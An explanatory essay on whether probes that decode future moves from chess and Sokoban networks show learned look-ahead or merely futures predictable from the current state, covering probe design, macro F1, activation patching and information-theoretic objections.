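# Telling Learned Look-Ahead from Statically Predictable Futures in Probe Studies

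## What a probe for future moves measures

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations of a larger neural network, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces the method's rise to a series of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tried to read properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from the activations of language networks. If a simple classifier could recover the property, the activations contained it in some accessible form.

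More recently, several groups have trained probes on game-playing networks to predict moves the networks will make later. These probes often succeed. One explanation is that the network computes future moves before it acts, roughly as a chess player thinks ahead. Another is that the later move is predictable from the board position, so a probe can find it even if the network never computed it in advance. Some of the interest comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that a network that reasons towards goals internally may have learned goals its designers did not intend.

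### Two networks that play games

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations of the current position and chooses a move from the results. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and studies the policy network alone (a policy maps situations to actions). This network takes one board position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass through its 15 layers. It has 109 million parameters and processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes 64 words, so each square has its own activations.

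The network is strong even without search. A bot that plays from a slightly smaller Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans and far above most amateurs. The network learned by imitating the output of tree searches that an earlier model had run, though its own design includes no search procedure.

The other test bed is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player moves up, down, left or right through a small walled grid and tries to push every box onto a target square, one box at a time. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

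*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, which plays Sokoban very well. The agent is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one move to the next, and this memory has the same layout as the board. The version studied in most later work has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick", and the three ticks give the agent nine layers of computation in sequence per move. The agent learned from reward alone. It has no built-in search procedure and no world model, which would be a separate component for predicting what the environment will do next.

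In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent for 250 million moves on 8×8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the standard test set.

### Building the probe

Bush and colleagues first had the trained agent play 3,000 games. At every move, they saved the 32 numbers that each layer of its memory held for each board square after the third tick.

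Then they labelled the recordings, which they could do only after each game had ended, because the labels describe what happened later. For every square at every moment, one label gives the direction (UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT) from which the agent will next step onto that square, or NEVER if the agent does not step there again before the game ends. A separate label with the same five values records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Once the agent has crossed a square, that square's label refers to the next visit, if there is one.

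The probe itself is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each class k it learns a list of 32 weights, w_k, and computes a score by multiplying those weights with the square's 32 activations g and adding up the products:

score(k) = w_k · g

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. It has 32 weights for each of the five classes, or 160 in total, which leaves it little room to memorise its training data. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the agent's three layers, and also larger ones that read a 3×3 patch of squares.

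Finally, they tested the probes on 1,000 further games, played on levels from a different set. The training recordings contain 106,600 positions from 3,000 games, about 35 per game. Holding out whole levels is important because neighbouring positions in one game are nearly identical, so a random split of positions would have put almost the same boards in both the training and test data.

The chess probe needs a different kind of label, because Jenner and colleagues worked with isolated puzzles instead of recorded games. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In one of them White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The probe has to name the landing square of the third move in the line, here h4, from activations that Leela computed before the first move. ("Move"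 in this work means one player's turn, so the third move is White's second.) To do so it compares every square y with t1, the landing square of the first move, which Leela's own output supplies:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t1) + c

Here h_y and h_t1 are the activations on the two squares, and the probe learns U, V and c. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities over all 64 squares. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece starts from. Jenner and colleagues trained on 70% of their 22,500 puzzles and tested on the rest.

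A Sokoban label records what the agent later did, good or bad, so it depends on the agent's habits as well as the level, whereas a chess label records the best line. Jenner and colleagues reduced this difference by keeping only puzzles in which Leela gives at least 50% probability to each correct move by the side it is playing. They also kept only puzzles in which a much weaker network gives the opponent's reply a high probability, because the third move cannot be predicted reliably if the second is uncertain.

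### Scoring the probe

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It suits the chess probe, which predicts one of 64 squares, so random guessing would be right about once in 64 tries.

Accuracy is misleading for the Sokoban labels because most squares are labelled NEVER. An agent solving a level walks over only part of the board and pushes boxes along a few short routes. It can never enter a wall square, so walls are always labelled NEVER, and towards the end of a game nearly every other square is too. Bush and colleagues' detailed scores imply that NEVER covers roughly 80% of squares for the agent's steps and about 90% for box pushes. A probe that always answered NEVER would therefore reach about 90% accuracy on box pushes without identifying any of them.

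Bush and colleagues report macro F1 for this reason. The calculation starts with two quantities for each class. For the class LEFT, precision is the share of the probe's LEFT answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true LEFT squares that the probe finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A probe that always answers NEVER has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on that class, for an F1 of about 0.95. It scores zero on the other four classes, so its macro F1 is about 0.19, which reflects its performance much better than its 90% accuracy does. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), a classifier that ignores the input can score at most one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.2 for five classes.

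Macro F1 corrects for the large number of NEVER labels, but it still mixes easy predictions with hard ones. It counts a push the agent will make on its next move the same as one thirty moves away. The score also depends on the test positions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on a DRC agent but took their data only from hard levels, which an agent cannot solve greedily, and left out the first five moves of every game because they thought the agent's plan was still forming. Two probes with the same score on different levels may have been tested on quite different tasks.

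### Changing the activations

Even a high-scoring probe shows only that information is present. Later layers may not use it, and Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing as one example. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

Activation patching swaps activations between two inputs to test which ones affect the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs a language model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a chosen few with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carried information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the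 landmark, the test cannot detect information they share. In chess, Jenner and colleagues make a small change to a position, such as removing a pawn, so that the best move is no longer best. They then copy activations from the altered board into a run on the original. A large drop in the probability of the right move means that the network depended on information in the overwritten activations. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may hold the same information and compensate.

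The alternative is to add a vector. A linear probe has already learned a direction w_k for each class, and Bush and colleagues simply add it to the activations on a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding the probe's weight vector w_k to the network's activations raises the probe's score for class k by the squared length of w_k, and this would happen with any network. The test is whether the agent then behaves as if the label were true, for instance by avoiding a square after the researchers add the vector for NEVER there. As a control, they add vectors of similar length from untrained probes. If the added vector is too large, it puts the network into states that it never reaches in ordinary play, and its behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to the label.

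### Look-ahead, search and planning

Look-ahead means computing likely future moves or states and using them to choose the present move. If a player sees that sacrificing her knight on g6 forces the pawn to capture and allows mate on h4, and she plays the sacrifice for that reason, she has looked ahead, even if she considered no other idea. Search is look-ahead that generates several continuations and compares them. The player would be searching if she also worked out a quieter move, judged it weaker and rejected it. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but they state that they did not test for search.

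Planning is the most contested of these words. Definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, usually require an explicit world model that the agent consults before acting, which would rule out the DRC agent. Bush and colleagues relax this requirement. In their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, using any method, and those sequences influence what it does.

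Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly, which is close to what Leela is. They chose to judge planning by behaviour alone, by whether an agent copes with new levels, learns from little data and plays better when given extra time to think. Bush and colleagues object that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour in the environments tested, so they look inside the network. A probe has little to add under a purely behavioural definition, but its results matter to those who think that planning depends on how the network arrives at its move.

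Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They count a plan as causally represented if a simple model can predict the network's future actions from its activations and editing the activations changes those actions to match. A network could pass this test with a single plan that it never compared with another.

A successful probe bears most directly on the first of Bush and colleagues' conditions, the forming of plans, but even there it can be interpreted in more than one way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of language models, gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, yet the task requires no planning. The same can happen in Sokoban. If a box is one square from a target with nothing in the way, anyone who sees the layout can guess the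 coming push, and an agent with the rule "push boxes onto neighbouring targets" will make it without computing anything beyond its next move. A forced recapture in a chess puzzle may be just as easy to predict.

The chess probe correctly predicts Leela's third move in 92% of test puzzles. Leela may have calculated that move in order to choose its first, or its activations may hold only features of the current position that happen to predict the third move. The probe's accuracy alone does not show which explanation is right.

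## The case that a decoded move shows look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues believe that in these puzzles Leela represents the third move and uses it to choose the first. They rely partly on the probe, but more on experiments that disturb Leela's activations and measure how much worse its choice of move becomes. The rival explanation they had in mind was that a network could play strong chess by adding up many simple rules, such as that knight forks tend to be good, without representing any later move.

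### Selecting hard puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which a program had extracted from human games. In each one, the player to move has an advantage and only one move keeps it. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve on sight, so the team removed those using a weaker network, Little Demon 2. It is a convolutional network in the Leela family with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 of Leela's size. They discarded a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any move the solving player has to make, including the follow-up after the opponent's reply.

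The team used a weak network to select hard puzzles. They also required that Leela find every correct move and that the opponent's reply be fairly obvious, which left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Lichess publishes difficulty ratings based on how human players do, but the team preferred a weak network because it measures what is hard for networks and because the same method works in domains without human ratings.

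Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking through a few puzzles by hand, and did not tune them on any later result. But early results partly motivated the decision to filter. In a post introducing the work, lead author Erik Jenner recalls that ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy measurements and often small effects, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of them. The measurements became cleaner as soon as the team applied the filter. He describes the filtered set as a way of studying one behaviour, Leela outperforming a smaller model.

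### Selecting the altered boards

Activation patching needs a second board for every puzzle, similar to the original but with a different best move. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each with a single change: a pawn added to an empty square, a pawn removed, or some other piece moved to an empty square. Jenner and colleagues then compared how the two networks reacted to each change, partly in log odds. For a move with probability p,

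log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

so a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and each further drop of 1 divides the odds by about 2.7.

They kept a candidate board only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%, while the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. They also dropped boards that made the position much better for the player to move, since on these the original move often stops being best only because a better one appears, such as taking a free queen. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

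If the change puts an enemy pawn where it attacks the landing square of the best move, the move becomes worse for an obvious reason. The weak network's output will usually change too, so the procedure rejects that board. It favours changes that affect Leela's output but not the weak network's. The team expected such changes to affect look-ahead but mostly not shallow rules.

### Patching one square at a time

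Leela's output layer scores each move using only the activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores future moves on the squares they involve. If so, in the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6 to mate with a rook on h4, the activations on h4 should affect Leela's decision to play the knight move.

To test this, they patched one square in one layer at a time and recorded the drop in the log odds of the right move. In the example, the altered square is h6, on the same file as h4. Patching h6 causes the largest drop in the early layers. Patching h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and patching g6 causes the largest drop in the late layers.

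Two of these squares had to matter, because the altered square is the only difference between the two input boards and Leela computes the move's score partly from g6 at the output. Nothing in the architecture requires h4 to matter. The same sequence appears on average over the whole dataset. Patching the landing square of the third move after layer 10 cuts the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

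For comparison, the team found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the largest of 61 effects in every puzzle, while the third move's landing square is fixed in advance.

The opponent's reply is also part of the line, yet its landing square shows no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply and the first move land on different squares. Jenner and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in their puzzles for the patch to disturb, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse. They also do not know why Leela seems to store this information on the square where a piece lands and hardly at all on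 the square where it starts.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

If h4 holds information about the future, some part of Leela has to carry it to g6 in time to affect the move. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions, which in Leela's case are squares. Leela has 360 heads, 24 in each layer. For every board, each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much one square receives from another.

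Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and found that L12H12, head 12 of layer 12, affected the right move far more than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in this head's attention table was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

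It is striking that one of the network's about 1.5 million attention entries can matter this much. The head's position also fits the patching results, since the third move's square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square takes over after layer 12. In the large majority of puzzles, though, removing this entry has much less effect. Other heads may do the same job there, or Leela may not need the information.

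A second group of heads is relevant to whether Leela works out what the third move would achieve. Many heads have tables that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. A knight head, for instance, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting example positions, the team identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads spread through the network. They reasoned that if Leela considers a rook landing on h4, it might use the rook heads to determine what the rook would attack from there.

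Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads that match the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's landing square. They left open the connection back to the square the piece comes from, so that Leela could still represent the move itself. They used puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This intervention removes far more than the single entry in L12H12, but its effect is also much more widespread. Jenner and colleagues add that these heads probably also serve many simpler purposes.

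Leela has a second output, an estimate of who will win. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions using the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the right move, and got broadly the same results. They expected this because the two outputs share nearly all of the network.

### The probe

The probe's design is based on the attention head L12H12. An attention head scores a pair of squares by multiplying the activations on each by a learned matrix and comparing the results. The probe does the same with two matrices, U and V, trained from scratch. Each has 32 rows and 768 columns, for a total of about 49,000 weights. That is far fewer than Leela has, but many more than the 160 in the simplest Sokoban probes. The second probe, which finds the piece's starting square, pairs each candidate square with the landing square of the third move instead of the first.

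Jenner and colleagues trained a separate pair of probes on each layer. Accuracy on the third move's landing square mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reaches 15%. They conclude from the gap that the probe alone cannot account for all of the accuracy, though a comparison with an untrained network does not show what kind of computation the training produced.

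The probe's accuracy comes partly from the forced lines in the filtered puzzles and partly from the probe being given the first move. Completing a line from its first move is easier than finding the line.

### Why the three results go together

The probe clearly decodes future moves, but it cannot show that Leela uses them. The interventions show that Leela uses some information, but identifying that information as a future move takes further argument. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview with Filan, Jenner said that the probing result on its own would be very suggestive but hard to interpret, and that he would be "pretty worried" about claims of mechanism that rested on it alone.

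The argument for reading the interventions as look-ahead is that other explanations don't seem to fit the results. If Leela played the knight to g6 because of a rule favouring knight checks against a cornered king, that rule would depend on the squares around the king. It would not explain why Leela keeps unusually important information on h4 or sends it to g6. The landing square of the third move also varies between puzzles, and what these squares have in common is their place in the best line, so it is hard to see how a general preference for certain parts of the board could produce the effect. Jenner told Filan that look-ahead is the only explanation his team could come up with, though he allowed that it is tricky to be sure there is no other.

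This is a good argument against rules that look only at the first move. It is weaker against a learned pattern that covers several moves at once, because such a pattern would also have to check whether the rook can use h4. A commenter on Jenner's post raised this objection, and Jenner answered that he sees a continuous spectrum from simple pattern recognition to very general algorithms, with Leela probably somewhere in the middle. He gave most weight to the attention heads, since they appear to do the same job across a broad range of positions.

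The three results are also less independent than they may seem, because they all come from the same filtered puzzles and the team copied the probe's form from the head it had already found. In the interview, Jenner said that the interventions have essentially no effect on some puzzles, even in the filtered set. His team examined some of these and could usually find a reason, but he conceded that "maybe that shouldn't convince readers". He also said that Leela often played worse when the team subtracted the probe's own direction from its activations, but random changes to the activations hurt its play about as much. The team has no experiment in which adding a vector makes Leela choose a different move, the kind of test Bush and colleagues ran on their Sokoban agent.

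### What the weak network controls for

Much of the argument depends on Little Demon 2, because it supplies both the puzzles and the altered boards. Its failure on a puzzle shows that the puzzle is hard for a network with 390,000 parameters, but doesn't show that solving it requires look-ahead. Leela is 280 times larger and can store many more patterns in more detail, so it could outperform the small network through memory alone. Little Demon 2 is also convolutional, so it passes information mainly between neighbouring squares, layer by layer, whereas any Leela head can connect opposite corners of the board in one step. The small network may fail to solve some puzzles only because the pieces involved are far apart.

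The team also has not shown that the weak network relies on shallow rules. It may look ahead itself in easier positions. In that case the filter would separate short or simple calculations from harder ones, and the discarded puzzles would include some that both networks solve by looking ahead. The choice of altered boards has a related problem, because the weak network gives the right move at most 10% probability even on the original board, so it has generally not found the idea that the alteration spoils. Its small reaction suggests that the change is not crudely obvious, but a larger network without look-ahead might well react to it.

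The filter also changes the mix of puzzles. The first two moves land on the same square in 47% of puzzles in the original collection and 83% after filtering. The typical case is a sacrifice, in which a piece moves to a square and the opponent captures it there. Weak networks may find sacrifices especially hard because a sacrifice loses material at first.

Jenner and colleagues report every experiment separately for puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square and for the remaining 17%. The effects are generally much stronger in the first group, but most results follow the same pattern in both. L12H12 is the exception. When the squares differ, zeroing its one special entry has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095, and the head as a whole matters much less. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may have a different function in these positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the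 learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later sorted the puzzles by which moves share a landing square and likewise found the head most important in the sacrifice pattern. The L12H12 result, the most striking in the case for look-ahead, therefore applies largely to sacrifices.

The team uses only puzzles that Leela solves because, if Leela plays the wrong move, it may have looked ahead along any of many wrong lines, and the team would not know which squares to examine. However, the effects do not seem to depend on Leela solving the puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports similar effects in puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output does not.

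### One line of play

Jenner and colleagues conclude that some form of look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions. In their preprint they called the findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead"; in the published version they call them "clear evidence". They acknowledge that they cannot describe the algorithm, that they studied only unusually complex positions, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do. The most important limit for this question is that they did not test for search, since they followed only a single line in each puzzle.

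Jenner keeps to the word "look-ahead" for this reason. In the post he describes a network that considers one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falls back on a safe-looking move chosen by rule of thumb. Such a network would look ahead without doing a full search. He strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, and told Filan about an informal test on a few positions with two ways to start a winning attack. When the team disrupted one of them, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they disrupted both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects combined, as if either attack had been enough. They did not publish this because they had no reliable way to find many puzzles of that type.

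The published experiments also do not show the order of the computation. Leela might start from an attractive mate on h4 and look for a move that makes it possible, or it might start from each candidate first move and compute what could follow. Either order would produce the same effects on h4 and g6. Jenner says the team chose its rough definition of look-ahead mainly because that was what they could show. He adds in the comments under his post that the results could not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other aim that usually coincides with winning.

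He is also cautious about how common look-ahead is. The mechanisms appear to be much less prevalent in random positions than in the filtered puzzles, and he thinks much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. He guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because a network probably cannot switch such circuits off completely, but that simple rules often determine the move anyway. In those positions, removing the look-ahead would not change Leela's choice, so experiments like these would not detect it.

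## The case that the future can be read from the present without planning

Probes can decode future moves, and Leela's choice often depends on the square where its next piece will land, but neither finding necessarily requires the network to calculate ahead. The present position may already determine what comes next, in which case a network's activations can predict its later moves without the network having worked them out.

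### The state already fixes the future

Suppose an agent always takes the same action in the same state, and the environment always responds to it in the same way. Sokoban has no randomness, and researchers can make a network deterministic by having it always take its most probable action. Write s_t for the state at step t, π for the policy and T for the rule that produces the next state:

a_t = π(s_t)

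s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

Putting π(s_t) in place of a_t makes the next state depend on the present state alone. Call this combined step F, so that F(s) = T(s, π(s)). Applying F k times gives the state k steps ahead, and the action the agent takes there is

a_{t+k} = π(F^k(s_t))

If an agent's policy is fixed and deterministic and the game is deterministic too, the opening position of a Sokoban level determines every move the agent will make until the game ends, whether it plans or follows a crude rule of thumb. Anyone with a copy of the agent and the game could find those moves by playing the game out. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that with a perfect model of the environment, nobody would need to train a predictor.

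Information theory turns this into a statement about probes. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the state fixes the later action, the state holds all the information there is about it. The network's activations h_t are themselves computed from the state, and the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem, rules out gaining information by computing:

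I(a_{t+k}; h_t) ≤ I(a_{t+k}; s_t)

Even a perfect planner's activations contain no more information about its next ten moves than the board itself does. They contain the same amount if different boards always produce different activations, because the board can then be recovered from the activations. A network can meet this condition without training, so a network with random weights that keeps every board distinct contains as much information about the agent's future as the trained agent does.

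Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this argument about language in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), responding to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that a network encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned grammar itself. They had already noted that if the activations lose no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

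Pimentel and colleagues took the language model BERT and a grammatical property G, such as a word's part of speech. They assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same activations. An inverse function BERT⁻¹ then exists, and applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

I(G; S) ≥ I(G; BERT(S)) ≥ I(G; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(G; S)

where S is the sentence. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all the terms are equal, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about BERT. They call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy, since in terms of information there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. Applied to a game-playing agent, the argument implies that a perfect probe would teach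 us about the game and the agent's habits.

The assumption that no two inputs produce the same activations is mild, because there are only countably many sentences, while activations can take uncountably many values. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) has since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models, provided that the network's components are smooth functions. Different prompts give different final activations with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same activations. Exceptions require a deliberate choice, such as giving two words the same input vector.

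The theorem doesn't cover Leela or the DRC agent, since neither is a decoder-only transformer, though by the counting argument, collisions are unlikely there too. A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns what the activations hold in principle, while the game probes read only one or a few squares at a time. In a randomly initialised network, one square's activations may carry very little about the far side of the board in any form a probe could use.

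Even so, the argument is a problem for anyone who treats decoding as sufficient evidence of planning. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, defines planning at some scale as the existence of decodable information about text at that scale before the model writes it. Under that definition, nearly any deterministic system plans if the probe is good enough. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, that a complex probe may use correlations to infer plans the model does not have.

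### Information that is there but hard to use

The data processing inequality limits the amount of information but does not account for how hard it is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that contain the enemy's plans in code. A reader without the key learns nothing from them. If we count only the information that a limited class of predictors can extract, computation such as decryption can create usable information. Similarly, the mate on h4 follows from the chess position and the rules, but a linear classifier given a list of pieces will not find it.

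So we can conclude that something has processed the input when information is easy to extract, but not merely because it is present. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend studying ease of extraction, which they say nobody had defined well. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one measure. It treats the probe as a way to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and measures how long the message must be. Labels that take a large probe or many examples to learn need a longer message.

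A probe's score can be a poor measure of how much information a representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues probed for parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they cannot contain less information than fastText's vector for it. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning the mapping from limited data. A gap between two probe scores therefore reflects how much easier one mapping is to learn than the other, for that probe and that amount of training data.

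On this account, the chess probe's 92% accuracy means that Leela's layers have computed something that makes the third move easy to read, but what they computed remains an open question. Chung and colleagues met the same ambiguity when hidden activations improved their predictions of a Sokoban agent's moves. They thought the activations might store plans, or might describe the present board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw board. They left it to interpretability research to determine which explanation is right.

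### Randomness and memory

Real agents often sample from their move probabilities, and some environments are random. Chung and colleagues built a Sokoban variant that replaces the agent's action with doing nothing a quarter of the time. In such settings the state does not determine the future, so even an ideal predictor will sometimes be wrong. Randomness lowers the best achievable score for both the board and the activations. The inequality still holds, because the activations at step t cannot contain the outcome of a random event at step t + 1.

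In chess, the opponent's choice also adds uncertainty, though less for the probe that Jenner and colleagues trained. Its label is the best line of play from the position, which depends only on the position and not on what a real opponent would do.

Memory makes more difference. The DRC agent's action depends on both the board and what it has carried over from earlier moves, so two games can reach the same board and continue differently. A probe on the agent's memory can therefore predict moves that no method could infer from the current board alone. This extra information isn't by itself evidence of planning, because the memory also records the past, such as which way the agent was walking or which box it pushed last. The fair comparison is with a predictor that has the whole history of the game. The memory is a function of that history, so the inequality applies again. The baseline probes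 that Bush and colleagues trained received only the current observation, so remembered history could account for some of the gap between those baselines and the probes on the agent's memory.

The same caution applies to some versions of Leela. Jenner and colleagues studied a variant that receives only the current position, but the deployed network, which Sandmann and colleagues used, also receives the previous seven. Those earlier positions show what both players have recently been trying to do.

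### What makes a future easy to read

The formal argument is compatible with most futures being hard to extract. The rival view therefore also depends on the futures researchers test often being easy to extract, and there are several reasons to expect this.

Some moves are forced, like the pawn's capture on g6 in the knight sacrifice. The first two moves share a landing square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, so the rule "the opponent captures on the square you just moved to" correctly predicts where the reply lands in those puzzles. The rule can't find the third move, which is the one the chess probe predicts, but its accuracy shows how regular the lines are in puzzles the team selected for difficulty.

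In Sokoban, the walls also make parts of the future predictable. An agent in a corridor one square wide can only go on or turn back, and it rarely has a reason to turn back. A box against the top wall can move only left or right, since the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it down. A probe that has picked up the layout can therefore rule out half of the push directions for that box without any information about the agent's intentions. The layout also determines that many squares must be labeled NEVER, such as the square of any box stuck in a corner.

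Actions also repeat, so a driving system trained by imitation can predict most of them by copying the previous one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The recorded expert driver, itself a control program in a simulator, repeats the same action until the light turns green. A program that copies the driver's previous action, without using any information about the road, makes only one mistake on the recording, but it would never move if it controlled the car. The paper adds that networks often learn to copy even when their input does not include past actions, because they can recover those actions from successive camera images. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*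 (2025) still treats the problem as a significant obstacle for driving planners.

A program with no grasp of traffic can therefore score almost perfectly on recorded driving. Similarly, a probe can accurately predict an agent's next few steps even if the agent has not planned them. Some probe designs can make this problem worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns against probes that decode a plan one action at a time, with each prediction feeding into the next. After correctly decoding "right, right", such a probe can predict another "right" by continuing the pattern, even if the activations do not specify an action that far ahead. The paper's probe therefore predicts all ten actions at once.

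Goals are often visible in advance as well. In Sokoban, the targets are on the board from the start, and boxes generally end up on them. A probe can therefore predict the boxes' paths fairly well by drawing a line from each box to a nearby target. Its accuracy then reflects the layout of the level more than how the agent chose its route.

The hardest source of predictability to rule out is overlap between the present decision and later ones. To judge whether the knight sacrifice on g6 works, any competent network has to represent that Black's king is short of squares and that a white rook can reach the h-file. Those facts also help predict the rook move that follows. Research on language models uses the term "breadcrumbs" for features like these, which the network computes because the present decision requires them but which also help predict later ones.

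Hanna and Ameisen could predict a model's later choice from activations that seem to have had little effect on it. They gave language models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. From the activations at the end of the prompt, a small probe could predict which of four common animals the model would pick, with a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. They then replaced those activations, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The probe had picked up something in the prompt that made certain animals more likely, but the model had apparently not yet settled on one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that other activations may also help determine the choice.

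### A corridor with two rooms

A small example shows how these easy predictions can outweigh the informative ones. An agent walks right along a corridor for six steps to a junction with one room above and one below, then goes up or down for three steps. Both rooms contain a target and a box to push onto it, but in one of them the push would leave the box blocking the way to the rest of the level. The agent always chooses the other room. The bad room is the upper one in half the levels and the lower one in the other half.

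At each of steps 1 to 7, three predictors use the state and the current action to predict the agent's action two steps ahead.

The copycat predicts that the agent will repeat its current action. It is correct at steps 1 to 4, when the agent is still at least two steps from the end of the corridor. At steps 5 and 6 it predicts "right", although the agent will have turned by the step being predicted. At step 7 the agent is already turning, so copying works again.

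The map rule uses the layout, including where the corridor ends, so it predicts a turn at steps 5 and 6. But both rooms contain a target, and the rule doesn't compute what the push would do, so it chooses between up and down at random and is right half the time.

The look-ahead predictor follows each push to its result, finds the one that blocks the way, and is right at every step.

| Predictor | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–6 | Step 7 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
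|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 0.60 |
| Map rule | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 on average | 1 of 1 | 6 of 7 (86%) | 0.78 |
| Look-ahead | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 1.00 |

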